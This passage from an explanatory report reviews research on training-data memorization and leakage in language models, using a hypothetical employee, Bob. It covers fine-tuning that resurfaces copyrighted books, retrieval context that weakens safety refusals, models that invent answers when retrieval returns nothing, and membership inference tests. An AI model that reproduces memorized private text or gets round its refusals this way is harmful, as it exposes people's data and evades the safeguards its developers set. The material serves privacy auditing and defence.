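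Adding more addresses to the training set also put the existing ones at greater risk. A model trained on the full set revealed 283 addresses, compared with 57 for a model trained on half of it. Leakage of the tenth of the addresses that every model had trained on increased by as much as 7.5 times. In *Hubble*, a password left a weaker trace in a larger dataset, but that dataset consisted mostly of unrelated text. Borkar and colleagues added more items of the same kind, as a company would by adding another year of staff records to its fine-tuning set. The model may have guessed some of the extra addresses, because work addresses are often based on people's names, but a correct guess still discloses the address.

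### Books that nobody supplied

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that fine-tuning can expose older text. The researchers, a different team from the Liu and colleagues who surveyed RAG protection, cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each. They then fine-tuned models to write each excerpt in its author's style, given the summary, a word count and the author's name. A company that sells a writing assistant might well train on such a task.

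The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which now have successors, on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They kept each test book out of the fine-tuning data. For 15 authors, they fine-tuned the models on that author's other books, and for the remaining 32, they used only novels by Haruki Murakami. For DeepSeek, they trained only a LoRA adapter. They then gave the model a summary of each excerpt, with none of the book's text as a lead-in, and collected 100 answers per excerpt.

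To score a book, software finds every run of at least five consecutive words that an answer shares with any part of the book. It discards matches that merely repeat phrases from the prompt, and marks the remaining words as covered. The score is

coverage = covered words / all words in the book

with the matches pooled over every excerpt and all 100 answers.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage and never produced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35% coverage when trained and tested on the same author, and 49% when trained on Murakami and tested on other authors. GPT-4o covered 92% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 86% of *Twilight*, and Gemini covered 85% of *Sapiens*. The longest unbroken passage, from *The Hunger Games*, was 467 words.

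However, most of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words: 77% in the tests of Murakami-trained models and 90% in the same-author tests. Two writers can easily produce the same five words by accident. When Liu and colleagues scored books against the fine-tuned models' answers for unrelated books, coverage still averaged 11.1%. GPT-4o scored lower than that before fine-tuning, so its earlier score is not evidence of memorization. Runs of 20 words or more, which rarely match by chance, covered roughly 6% of the average book in the Murakami tests and 1% in the same-author tests.

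The figures of 85% and above are therefore a poor guide to how much of a typical book someone could read this way, though they are a better guide for a few very popular books. Passages of at least 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline* and 41 to 44% of *The Hunger Games*, *Twilight* and *Sapiens*. Even for these books, the totals combine 100 answers to each summary, and a reader without the book would have to work out which answers were accurate and how to order them.

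Liu and colleagues tested whether the summaries used as prompts could explain the reproduced text, since GPT-4o wrote them from the book's text and kept the characters' names and the order of events. How closely a summary resembled its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest passage the model reproduced. Many of the passages came from parts of the book that the prompt did not describe, so a user can receive memorized text without asking for it. For GPT-4o, this mismatch occurred in 40% of the passages longer than 20 words, and 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt of *Midnight's Children*.

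### Which part of the fine-tuning brings the text back?

Models fine-tuned on Murakami's novels reproduced hundreds of consecutive words from other authors' books, which getting better at imitating novelists would not explain. To check whether the effect was specific to Murakami, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, and the results closely matched those for Murakami. They also fine-tuned models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. These models reproduced about as much of it as the Murakami-trained ones had.

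Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had far less effect. The researchers used the same task and as many examples as in the Murakami training, but coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose only slightly and almost no long passages appeared, so the task alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the model's pretraining data, as Woolf's widely copied novels almost certainly do. The comparison gives this explanation some support, but it rests on a single test book, and the machine-written stories also differ from Woolf in style. Fine-tuning on published prose that was not in the pretraining data would test the explanation better.

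Llama 3.1 405B provides more direct evidence of where the text was before fine-tuning. Meta released this model's weights both after pretraining and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and suitable replies. Instruction tuning is part of alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse some requests. The pretrained version reached 92% coverage and reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. In the instruction-tuned version, coverage fell to between 10.5 and 24.5%, not far above chance. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned that version on Murakami, coverage rose to between 49.7 and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

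Murakami's novels do not contain the text of these other books, so that text must have stayed in the weights even after instruction tuning made the model stop producing it.

*Memorization* (2025), a study of books in Llama 3.1 70B, supports this account but shows that recovery is uneven. The instruction-tuned model reproduced almost nothing beyond noise. After fine-tuning on 500 or more samples, its scores rose noticeably for five books, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* returned to about 90%, close to the pretrained model's score. The same fine-tuning barely changed the pretrained model's scores, which suggests that it restored access to the books and added little new memory of them. The scores for four other books did not recover. The method may have been too weak, or instruction tuning may have done lasting damage to the model's memory of them.

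### What can a customer's fine-tuning job expose?

A vendor's model that a customer has fine-tuned may output books the customer never supplied or licensed. The Woolf result shows that this can happen even when the customer's training data is entirely lawful. The risk probably depends on the fine-tuning task, since the book experiments trained models to write long passages in an author's voice. Fine-tuning a model to sort support tickets may expose much less, but none of these experiments tested that.

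Restricted office documents are less likely to resurface in this way if they were only in the pretraining data. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, coverage was higher for more popular books, and very few internal files are widely copied online. Personal details from pretraining are a more plausible worry. Borkar and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can uncover them, though their experiment tracked addresses that the model learned during fine-tuning itself.

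Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at judging which text in its context it may share. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that used emails and files appropriately but without asking permission first. The models' accuracy on a benchmark of 493 situations, which tests judgments about what an assistant may share, fell by an average of 70% relative to its starting level. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5% in models trained on the same requests with an assistant that asked first. Fine-tuning on ordinary customer-support conversations lowered accuracy by 17 to 19% in the two models tested, while scores on a safety benchmark barely changed.

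Liu and colleagues cite this work alongside their own, but it concerns a different kind of leak. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the private details were in the model's input or its stored notes about the user, not memorized in training. In a company with a retrieval system, this kind of leak would happen if the assistant fetched the pay policy for a manager who may read it, then quoted it in an email to someone who may not.

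A second round of fine-tuning is the case that matters most for Bob. Suppose the company trains its model on the internal archive, tests it, and cannot extract the pay policy. The sales department then fine-tunes that model on its own emails, which contain nothing about pay. Evidence from email addresses and books suggests this second round could make the policy extractable, although nobody has yet shown this for a whole office document. The earlier test result no longer applies to the new model, so the company would need to test again for documents from every earlier round as well as the sales emails.

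## Does retrieval stop a model from using what it memorized?

The extraction experiments described so far tested models without retrieval. In Bob's assistant, retrieved passages could plausibly make the model less likely to repeat what it memorized, because a page about job titles makes more text about job titles likely and leaves less probability for the sentences of a memorized pay policy. If this effect were strong and dependable, a company that already uses retrieval would get some protection for the text in its model's weights without adding another safeguard.

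### The result from 2024

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, gave this idea its first strong support. They tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model whose training data included the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts such as "Please email me at" and counted the personal details from the archive in its replies. They also gave it the first 100 tokens of 1,000 emails and counted how many it continued in roughly the original words. They ran both tests with several kinds of text in front of the prompt.

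| Text in front of the prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Emails reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 211 |
| Protective instruction | 252 | 7 | 203 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from another archive | 4 | 17 | 33 |

Because the count fell from 245 addresses to 2, Zeng and colleagues suggested that a model with retrieval may protect its training data better than the same model alone. Protective instructions such as "Avoid producing any sensitive data" did nothing to protect email addresses. But GPT-Neo had not been trained to follow instructions, so this result is weak evidence about current assistants.

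Other rows of the table make the result less reassuring. With Wikipedia passages in the context, the model still reconstructed 70 emails, a third of the original number. Adding random characters reduced the number of addresses it produced by three quarters, so part of the effect came from disturbing a very short prompt, regardless of the added text's content. Random characters made almost no difference when the prompt contained 100 tokens of a real email.

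Of the retrieved texts, the emails are most like the office documents that the assistant at Bob's company mostly fetches. Retrieving emails reduced the number of memorized phone numbers the model gave out only from 27 to 17, and the model also gave out 65 phone numbers from the retrieved emails. The counts are small, but they suggest that retrieving passages similar to the training data may protect some details less well than retrieving encyclopedia passages.

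### Which texts remain extractable?

A lower total can hide what happens to individual texts. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested the 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2 on 50,000 random passages of web text from a public training collection. For each passage, they computed the probability that the model would continue the opening with the true next 32 tokens, first with nothing in front of the opening, then with the most similar document from a separate collection, and then with the least similar one.

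Satvaty and colleagues counted a text as exposed if the natural logarithm of its probability was above −16. A text at this threshold has about one chance in 9 million of appearing in any one sample, which means the model gives each of its 32 tokens a 61% chance on average. An attacker would need about six million samples for an even chance of getting the text, more than Bob could collect by typing. The researchers chose a loose threshold because they wanted to see when texts became exposed or stopped being exposed. They found the same pattern with stricter cut-offs, up to −10, or one chance in about 22,000.

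Most exposed texts stayed exposed whatever context came before them. Satvaty and colleagues call these the robust core. Other texts were close to the threshold, and context could move them to either side of it. With openings of 32 tokens, Llama had 116 exposed texts on its own and 95 when a similar document came first. The reported overlap between the two sets implies that the document hid 28 texts and exposed seven new ones. Falcon had 44 exposed texts in both conditions, but seven of them were different, so comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that retrieval changed nothing.

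Longer openings made the added document matter less. With 128-token openings, Llama had 659 exposed texts on its own and 672 with a similar document, and about 635 texts were exposed in both cases. At that length, retrieval gave no overall protection even by this measure.

Two examples from Satvaty and colleagues show how much a single document can change a model's chance of reproducing a text. OLMo had about one chance in 2,100 of completing the opening of a US government release on personal income, including the correct dollar figure. Adding a passage about Alaska's oil taxes in front lowered that to one in a billion. Llama had one chance in 1.7 billion of continuing the first lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Adding retrieved text that included a question about a word for someone who loves silence raised that to about one in 6,700. Keats's opening lines also mention silence, so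 a related passage may sometimes help a model recall a text.

However, some of the exposed texts are not evidence of memory. In the Falcon example of a text that context exposed, the opening is a forum post that starts to repeat itself, and the "recovered" ending is the rest of the repetition, so the model could have copied it from the opening. Satvaty and colleagues did not exclude such cases, so they may have overestimated the core, especially at 128 tokens, where the longer opening gives a model more text to copy.

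They also scored each text as a direct continuation of its opening, without the markers that separate a user's message from an assistant's reply. Adding those markers lowered measured memorization by much more than any retrieved document did. The absolute numbers are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot user would see. More important for Bob, context changes which texts can be extracted from the model, so a test without retrieval can miss some of what the finished system exposes.

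### What happens over a conversation?

Bob can also ask follow-up questions, which neither study tested. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) ran scripted ten-turn conversations with three open models trained on the Enron emails. The first message was the opening twelve words of a real email, usually its "From" and "To" lines. The other nine were fixed phrases such as "My office number at Enron is". At each turn, the retriever added two passages from a Wikipedia collection. The researchers verified that this collection contained none of the target addresses or phone numbers.

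The opening message held about four real addresses on average, and a model that repeats one of them has only copied it. Khaderi and colleagues therefore counted an address or phone number only if it exactly matched one in the archive and appeared nowhere in the model's input at that turn, including the passages and any earlier messages. For example, if a model repeats an address from the opening message and then gives a different real one, the score is one. They also counted each item at most once per conversation. In their main experiment, between 29 and 53% of all matches were already in the input, so counting every match would have overstated what the models recalled.

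The table gives the average number of items disclosed per conversation, with the history either cleared before each new message or kept in full.

| Model | Earlier messages | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% |
| GPT-J 6B | Kept | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Kept | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% |
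| Pythia 12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Pythia 12B | Kept | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% |

Retrieval reduced disclosure in every row, but keeping the conversation history, as a normal chatbot does, undid most of that reduction. Keeping the history multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9 when retrieval was on, but had no consistent effect when it was off.

Khaderi and colleagues then varied how many earlier turns the system kept. Keeping one turn raised disclosure at least as much as keeping all of them, so a company can't get most of the benefit of clearing the history by only shortening it. This is probably because even one earlier exchange contains email-like text, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Clearing the whole history would make the assistant much less useful, since it couldn't tell what Bob meant by "and for a manager?"

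The researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from the same collection to test whether their content mattered. With the history cleared, random passages produced 91 to 99.5% of the reduction. With the history kept, they produced 47 to 78%, but those results were too noisy to show whether content mattered. The reduction seems to come mostly from the presence of extra text, whatever its content. That fits the effect of random characters on GPT-Neo and counts against the idea that the model stops using its memory because it has found a better source.

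Some of the counted items may be guesses, since Enron addresses usually follow the pattern firstname.lastname. But when Khaderi and colleagues removed every address a model could have built from words in its input or reply, keeping the history still multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.4. An outsider would have had trouble using the output, because only 18 to 28% of the new email addresses the models produced were real addresses from the archive.

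Retrieval did not reduce disclosure in every setting. When the researchers used greedy decoding on GPT-J and cleared the history, retrieval raised disclosure from 0.02 to 0.09 items per conversation. Both figures are tiny, but a company shouldn't assume that adding passages always helps.

The models in all three studies are small and old, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters and release dates from 2021 to 2024. Researchers use such models partly because they need to know what a model trained on, and the companies behind the strongest systems don't publish that. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia also had no training as assistants. A current model probably memorizes more and makes better use of retrieved passages, so the effect in Bob's assistant could be larger or smaller. All three studies also tested text from pre-training. A model forms stronger memories when a company fine-tunes it on a few thousand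 files, and those memories may be harder for retrieved passages to suppress, as were the strongly exposed texts in Satvaty and colleagues' study.

### When the permission check removes the answer

None of these experiments included a permission check, so applying their results to Bob is an inference. If the check blocks the pay policy but lets through the handbook page on job titles, the studies suggest that the model is less likely to recite the policy, by an amount that depends on how much of the conversation the system keeps. If the check blocks every passage, the context holds little more than the developer's instructions and Bob's question, which is close to the condition without retrieval, in which GPT-Neo output 245 addresses.

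The low recall in Arceo and Narsing's test of post-filtering suggests that uncleared users are especially likely to get an empty result. The side benefit of retrieval would then be smallest for the people the document's permissions exclude. A cleared colleague, who gets plenty of passages, is allowed to read the policy anyway.

When retrieval doesn't return the answer, a model may give a false one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft, including 300 about features that appeared in the game's wiki only after the paper's document collection ended. The models could use both the retrieved passages and their own knowledge. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, and the right response was to say that the available information didn't cover it. Llama 3.3 70B, given no passages,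 answered eight points, when the true figure is four. Qwen3 32B, given passages that listed other kinds of armour, replied that no such item existed.

Without retrieval, the models correctly indicated that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time. With one round of retrieval, this rose to 56.4%, even though the passages couldn't contain the answer. Related passages seem to help a model detect that the answer is missing. Bob doesn't get that help when the permission check removes every passage.

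The models could not have learned the answers to these questions, so their wrong replies were inventions. The older wiki did answer Thakur and colleagues' other 700 questions, so those are closer to the case of a memorized document. Given no passages, every configuration they tested (a model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off) attempted at least 69.9% of them. Average accuracy was 24.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 54.1%. When retrieval supplies nothing and the instructions allow it, models usually answer from memory, which would give Bob the pay policy if the model had memorized it.

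An assistant that searches again after a poor first result may be more likely to answer without the information it needs. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two further searches, the rate at which the models correctly admitted they couldn't answer fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, first admitted that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching further, it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Bob's assistant might likewise follow a blocked search with several more, and collect permitted passages that are about pay but don't answer his question.

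Newer or larger models were no better at declining unanswerable questions in this test. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in over 30 models, using passages deliberately made flawed or insufficient. On tasks with several documents, even the leading models of the time responded correctly in fewer than half of cases, and neither size nor longer reasoning helped. The paper found that developers can train this skill, but Thakur and colleagues' results suggest that such training can also make a model decline answerable questions. One 3-billion-parameter model trained this way declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

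### Can an instruction keep the model to its sources?

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the passages. The evidence on whether models obey is mixed.

Such an instruction worked best in *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, on general-knowledge questions. The model answered 83.7% correctly when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge. Fasolino then supplied three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". It declined all 147 times, even though it had answered most of the same questions correctly without the passages.

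By contrast, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that models can add their own knowledge even when told to use only the retrieved documents. They asked eleven models more than 5,000 harmful questions, each with the five best-matching Wikipedia passages. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same whether the models were told to use only the passages or allowed to add their own knowledge. In a sample of unsafe answers that came from harmless passages, models told to use only the passages had frequently added their own knowledge.

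Some of that knowledge did not appear when An and colleagues asked the same questions without retrieval. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with retrieved passages. They suspect that safety training had taught the model to refuse bare questions, but that requests to summarise documents looked too different to trigger the same refusals. In this case, retrieval brought out information stored in the weights. A company that trains its assistant to refuse questions about pay would therefore need to check that it still refuses when the context contains passages about job titles.

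The two studies differ in ways that may explain the results. Fasolino gave the model an exact phrase to fall back on and passages unrelated to the question, which made it easy to notice that the information was missing. The passages in An and colleagues' tests were on the right subject, as most of Bob's would be. But Bob's question is an ordinary one, like the questions in Fasolino's test. That test covered only 37 distinct questions and one small model. Neither study tested a memorized restricted document or a user who kept pressing after a refusal.

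*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports a test in which such instructions influenced, but did not fully determine, which source a model used. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, relied on its own knowledge 45.6% of the time under a neutral instruction and 60.0% of the time when told to use only that knowledge. Telling it to use only the document increased its reliance on the document, but also made it more likely to accept false statements in it.

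A strict instruction also reduces the number of correct answers, which gives engineers a reason to loosen it. Fasolino's model answered 77.6% of the questions correctly with the passages his search found, about six percentage points less than with no passages. It could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant passage. Thakur and colleagues likewise found that a context-only prompt from *RefusalBench* made models decline many questions they could have answered.

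Some published retrieval prompts explicitly allow the model to fall back on memory. One in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instructs the model to "please answer the question based on your knowledge" when the passages don't help. The prompt in *CoinRAG* (2026), a method for making retrieval faster, also lets the model use its own knowledge as a last resort. This is sensible for the trivia questions that such systems are usually tested on. But if a company has fine-tuned its model on restricted files, the same instruction would direct the model to its memory of those files whenever the permission check kept them out of the retrieved passages.

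An engineer can remove that line. In the simplest case, where the search returns no permitted passages, the software can also send Bob a fixed reply without calling the model. But if the search returns the handbook page on job titles, the model still has to write the answer, and the pay policy is still in its weights.

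## Can anyone tell whether a document was in the training data?

The pay policy can leak from the model's weights only if some version of it was in the training data. Staff at Bob's company can check their own fine-tuning files, but few people outside the model's developer know what was in the pre-training data.

Suppose Bob receives an anonymous copy of a memo about closing his office. If he could show that the company's model trained on the memo, he would have good evidence that it was genuine. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested this kind of inference on hospital discharge records, where confirming that someone's record is in the dataset reveals that the person was in hospital. A publisher may want similar evidence that a developer used its articles without permission. Bob and the publisher already have the text,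 so they don't need the model to reproduce it. They only need to know whether the model trained on it.

### Scores and thresholds

A membership inference attack computes a score for a text and predicts that the text was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call the texts that really were in the training data members. One simple score is the model's loss on the text:

loss(x) = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

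Here T is the number of tokens in the text x, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so an attacker can guess that any text with a loss below some value was in the training data. This guess can be wrong because some texts, such as standard confidentiality notices, are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them.

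The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. Researchers summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack with a high AUC can still wrongly flag many non-members, so researchers usually also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

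### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack accounts for predictable text by estimating what loss to expect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it at a larger scale than anyone had before. (Some of the same researchers also measured extraction by repeated sampling.) The team trained many reference models of the same design as the target model, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so about half of the reference models had trained on any given text.

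The attacker computes every reference model's loss on the text, which gives one spread of losses for the models that trained on it and another for those that didn't. The score compares how well the target model's own loss fits each spread:

score(x) = p(loss | trained on x) / p(loss | did not train on x)

A score of 1 means the loss gives no evidence either way. As an invented example, suppose losses on the pay policy follow a bell curve centered on 2.0 for models that trained on it and another centered on 2.1 for models that didn't, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 1.95, the score is about 2.7, so this loss is about 2.7 times as likely from a model that trained on the policy as from one that didn't.

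Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. In typical conditions, with one pass over the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. In a test on one model, half of the texts in the pool were members of its training data. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, 287 were not.

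An outsider can't train 128 copies of a commercial model, so Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well attacks that use less computing power could do in the same setting. That limit may be higher for today's much bigger models. When the researchers kept the dataset the same size, larger models were easier to attack, but developers also train larger models on more data, which can make them harder to attack.

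Attacks that need only the target model take less computation but do worse. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such attacks on versions of Pythia with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used a copy of each model saved partway through training. Texts from before that point served as members, and texts from after it served as non-members. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data before training, so the two groups differed only in whether the saved model had seen them. AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and given the margin of error, none was distinguishable from guessing.

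### Why earlier attacks looked better

Many earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8, mostly because their members and non-members were different kinds of text. A popular test set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An article about a 2023 referendum can be identified as a non-member from its subject alone. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, and had no access to the model under test, caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate. The best membership attack on the same test set did far worse.

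*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only a chatbot's text output. The attack supplies the first half of a document, collects 50 continuations and measures how many words they share with the real second half. Against GPT-4o, it had an AUC of 0.83 on Wikipedia articles split by date. The AUC fell to 0.55 on a harder set, which the researchers built from older and newer versions of the same articles so that the topics matched.

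Cleaning the data can cause the same problem. If a developer removes duplicates from the training set but not from the comparison set, the two will contain different mixes of text. Removing comparison texts that overlap with the training data doesn't reliably fix this, because the two sets were still filtered differently. Wang and colleagues mention a test set made this way. On parts of it, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86.

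Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided these differences by choosing at random which documents to add to the training data. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which one in each pair to add. They then repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B with the added documents. The developer's own version of the model was trained on the same data in the same order without them, so it was an almost perfect reference model.

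For documents the model saw only once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767. This beat every result Hayes and colleagues got in typical conditions, but at a 1% false positive rate it identified only 3.8% of the training documents. A refined score identified 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each document source. A real attacker would not have such an exact reference model, and attacks without any reference model stayed close to chance.

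### What is a positive result worth?

Suppose a lawyer has 10,000 candidate files, 100 of which were in a model's training data. The lawyer runs an attack that correctly flags 5% of those 100 files and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is within the range that Banaei and colleagues found for single documents.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 99 |
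| Not flagged | 95 | 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The attack flags 104 files, of which only 5 (4.8%) were in the training data. That is better than picking files at random, which would be right 1% of the time, but a flag is far too unreliable to show that any one file was in the training data. Most flags are wrong because 9,900 of the files tested were not in the training data, and a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 99 of them.

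Bob's position is different because he has one memo and some reason to think the model trained on it. If he starts with a probability of 50%, a positive result raises it to 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. However, the attack would give a positive result only one time in twenty even if the model had trained on the memo. A negative result would lower the probability only to 49%, so Bob would most likely learn almost nothing.

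Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, a problem that the average false positive rate conceals. They imagine an auditor using an attack to persuade a judge that a company trained on sensitive data, and the company replying by showing how often the attack is wrong about similar data. Many office documents closely resemble others. A positive result on Bob's memo might mean that the model had trained on an earlier draft or, if the memo is a fake, on the real memo about another office that somebody edited to make it.

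### Repeated documents, fine-tuning and whole collections

Membership inference works much better on text that the model has seen several times. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into the training data up to 32 times, the effect on the model's loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Somewhere between four and eight copies, the attack began to identify most members at a 1% false positive rate. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes over a dataset also raised the attack's AUC, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters, though the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not improve in the same way.

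Fine-tuning makes repeated passes over its data, so it should leave clearer evidence than pre-training does. Hallinan and colleagues tested TÜLU, a family of models fine-tuned on a known mixture of instructions and replies. The best attacks, which used the models' loss, reached an AUC of 0.92 on the 65-billion-parameter version, and the text-only attack reached 0.86. Those figures are probably too high, because the non-members came from instruction datasets left out of the mixture, which may differ in style from the ones included. Still, if Bob's company made five passes over its files, the findings on repetition suggest that the pay policy would be easier to detect than a web page the model saw once.

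A document's effect on the model also depends on when it appeared in training. In the OLMo experiment, documents from roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Later training to make the model a useful assistant erased much less, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the full official procedure. A developer therefore can't count on this later training to hide which documents a model learned from.

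The largest gains come from testing a whole collection at once. A single document's score is noisy, but averaging over many documents cancels much of the noise. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs a test would need to detect training on a collection four times out of five, while raising a false alarm one time in twenty. The test needed 13 pairs with their near-perfect reference model, 14 with an official model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the model as it stood before that training stage. A publisher with thousands of articles therefore has a much better chance of showing that a developer used its archive than of showing that the developer used one particular article.

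The matched pairs are essential because training on some documents makes a model better at predicting others like them. In the OLMo experiment, inserting some papers into the training data raised the average probability of a token by about 4% in papers that were never inserted. Being in the training data added only about 2%. If a model predicts a publisher's articles unusually well, the reason might be that it was trained on a competitor's articles about the same events.

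### Can a membership attack prove anything in court?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these attacks can't give convincing evidence that a commercial model trained on a particular text. To persuade a judge, an owner would need to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent developer. The relevant false positive rate is

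P(the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x)

To measure the test's false positive rate, someone would have to retrain the same model without the document, ideally many times, and count how often the test still flagged the document. The document's owner doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford the computing.

Owners can try to estimate the rate from other texts that the model certainly didn't see, but Zhang and colleagues object to each way of choosing them. Newer articles differ from older ones in date and topic. Articles from just before and just after the training cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have collected the newspaper's pages a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. An author could use unpublished drafts for comparison, but a finished article usually differs from its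 drafts, and publication changes what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this last problem by supposing that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally well have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer had removed every passage of her books from its training data. The model would still have trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter, so it would assign a much higher probability to text from the books with the name "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne". The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

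This argument is very strong for closed commercial models. It is weaker where a developer publishes its data and training recipe, as OLMo's developers do. Banaei and colleagues found that an independently trained reference achieved 92% of their near-perfect reference's advantage over chance, so an owner with enough money could come close to the missing comparison. But the owner can already learn most of what they want to know from the published data.

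Owners can get sound evidence if they prepare before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If the site later suspects a model, it computes the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives, or a large sample of them, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the number, the real one is no more likely than any other to come near the top. For a set X of possible numbers,

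P(the real number is among the top k by chance) ≤ k / |X|

A document's owner can plant a randomly chosen nine-digit number in it. There are a billion such numbers, so if the model was not trained on the document, the planted number has at most a 1% chance of ranking among the 10 million to which the model assigns the highest probability. The owner doesn't need to train another model for comparison, because they know exactly how the number was chosen. An organisation can use the same test to audit its own models.

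The bound on false accusations holds only if the choice was random and the number didn't spread to other pages. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend text that human readers are unlikely to notice, such as a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code. But a developer's cleaning software may remove such text before anything else. The bound doesn't cover missed detections, and the test may well miss a string that appeared only once among trillions of training tokens. Planting text also can't help with articles that developers have already collected. On similar grounds, Zhang and colleagues accept statistical watermarks, which an owner builds into the wording of a text before release.

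They also accept extraction as proof, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long and unusual passage by chance. Publishers have relied on this kind of evidence in lawsuits. But models never reproduce most of their training documents word for word. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' strongest attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a document was not in the training data.

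### Is the document in the retrieval store?

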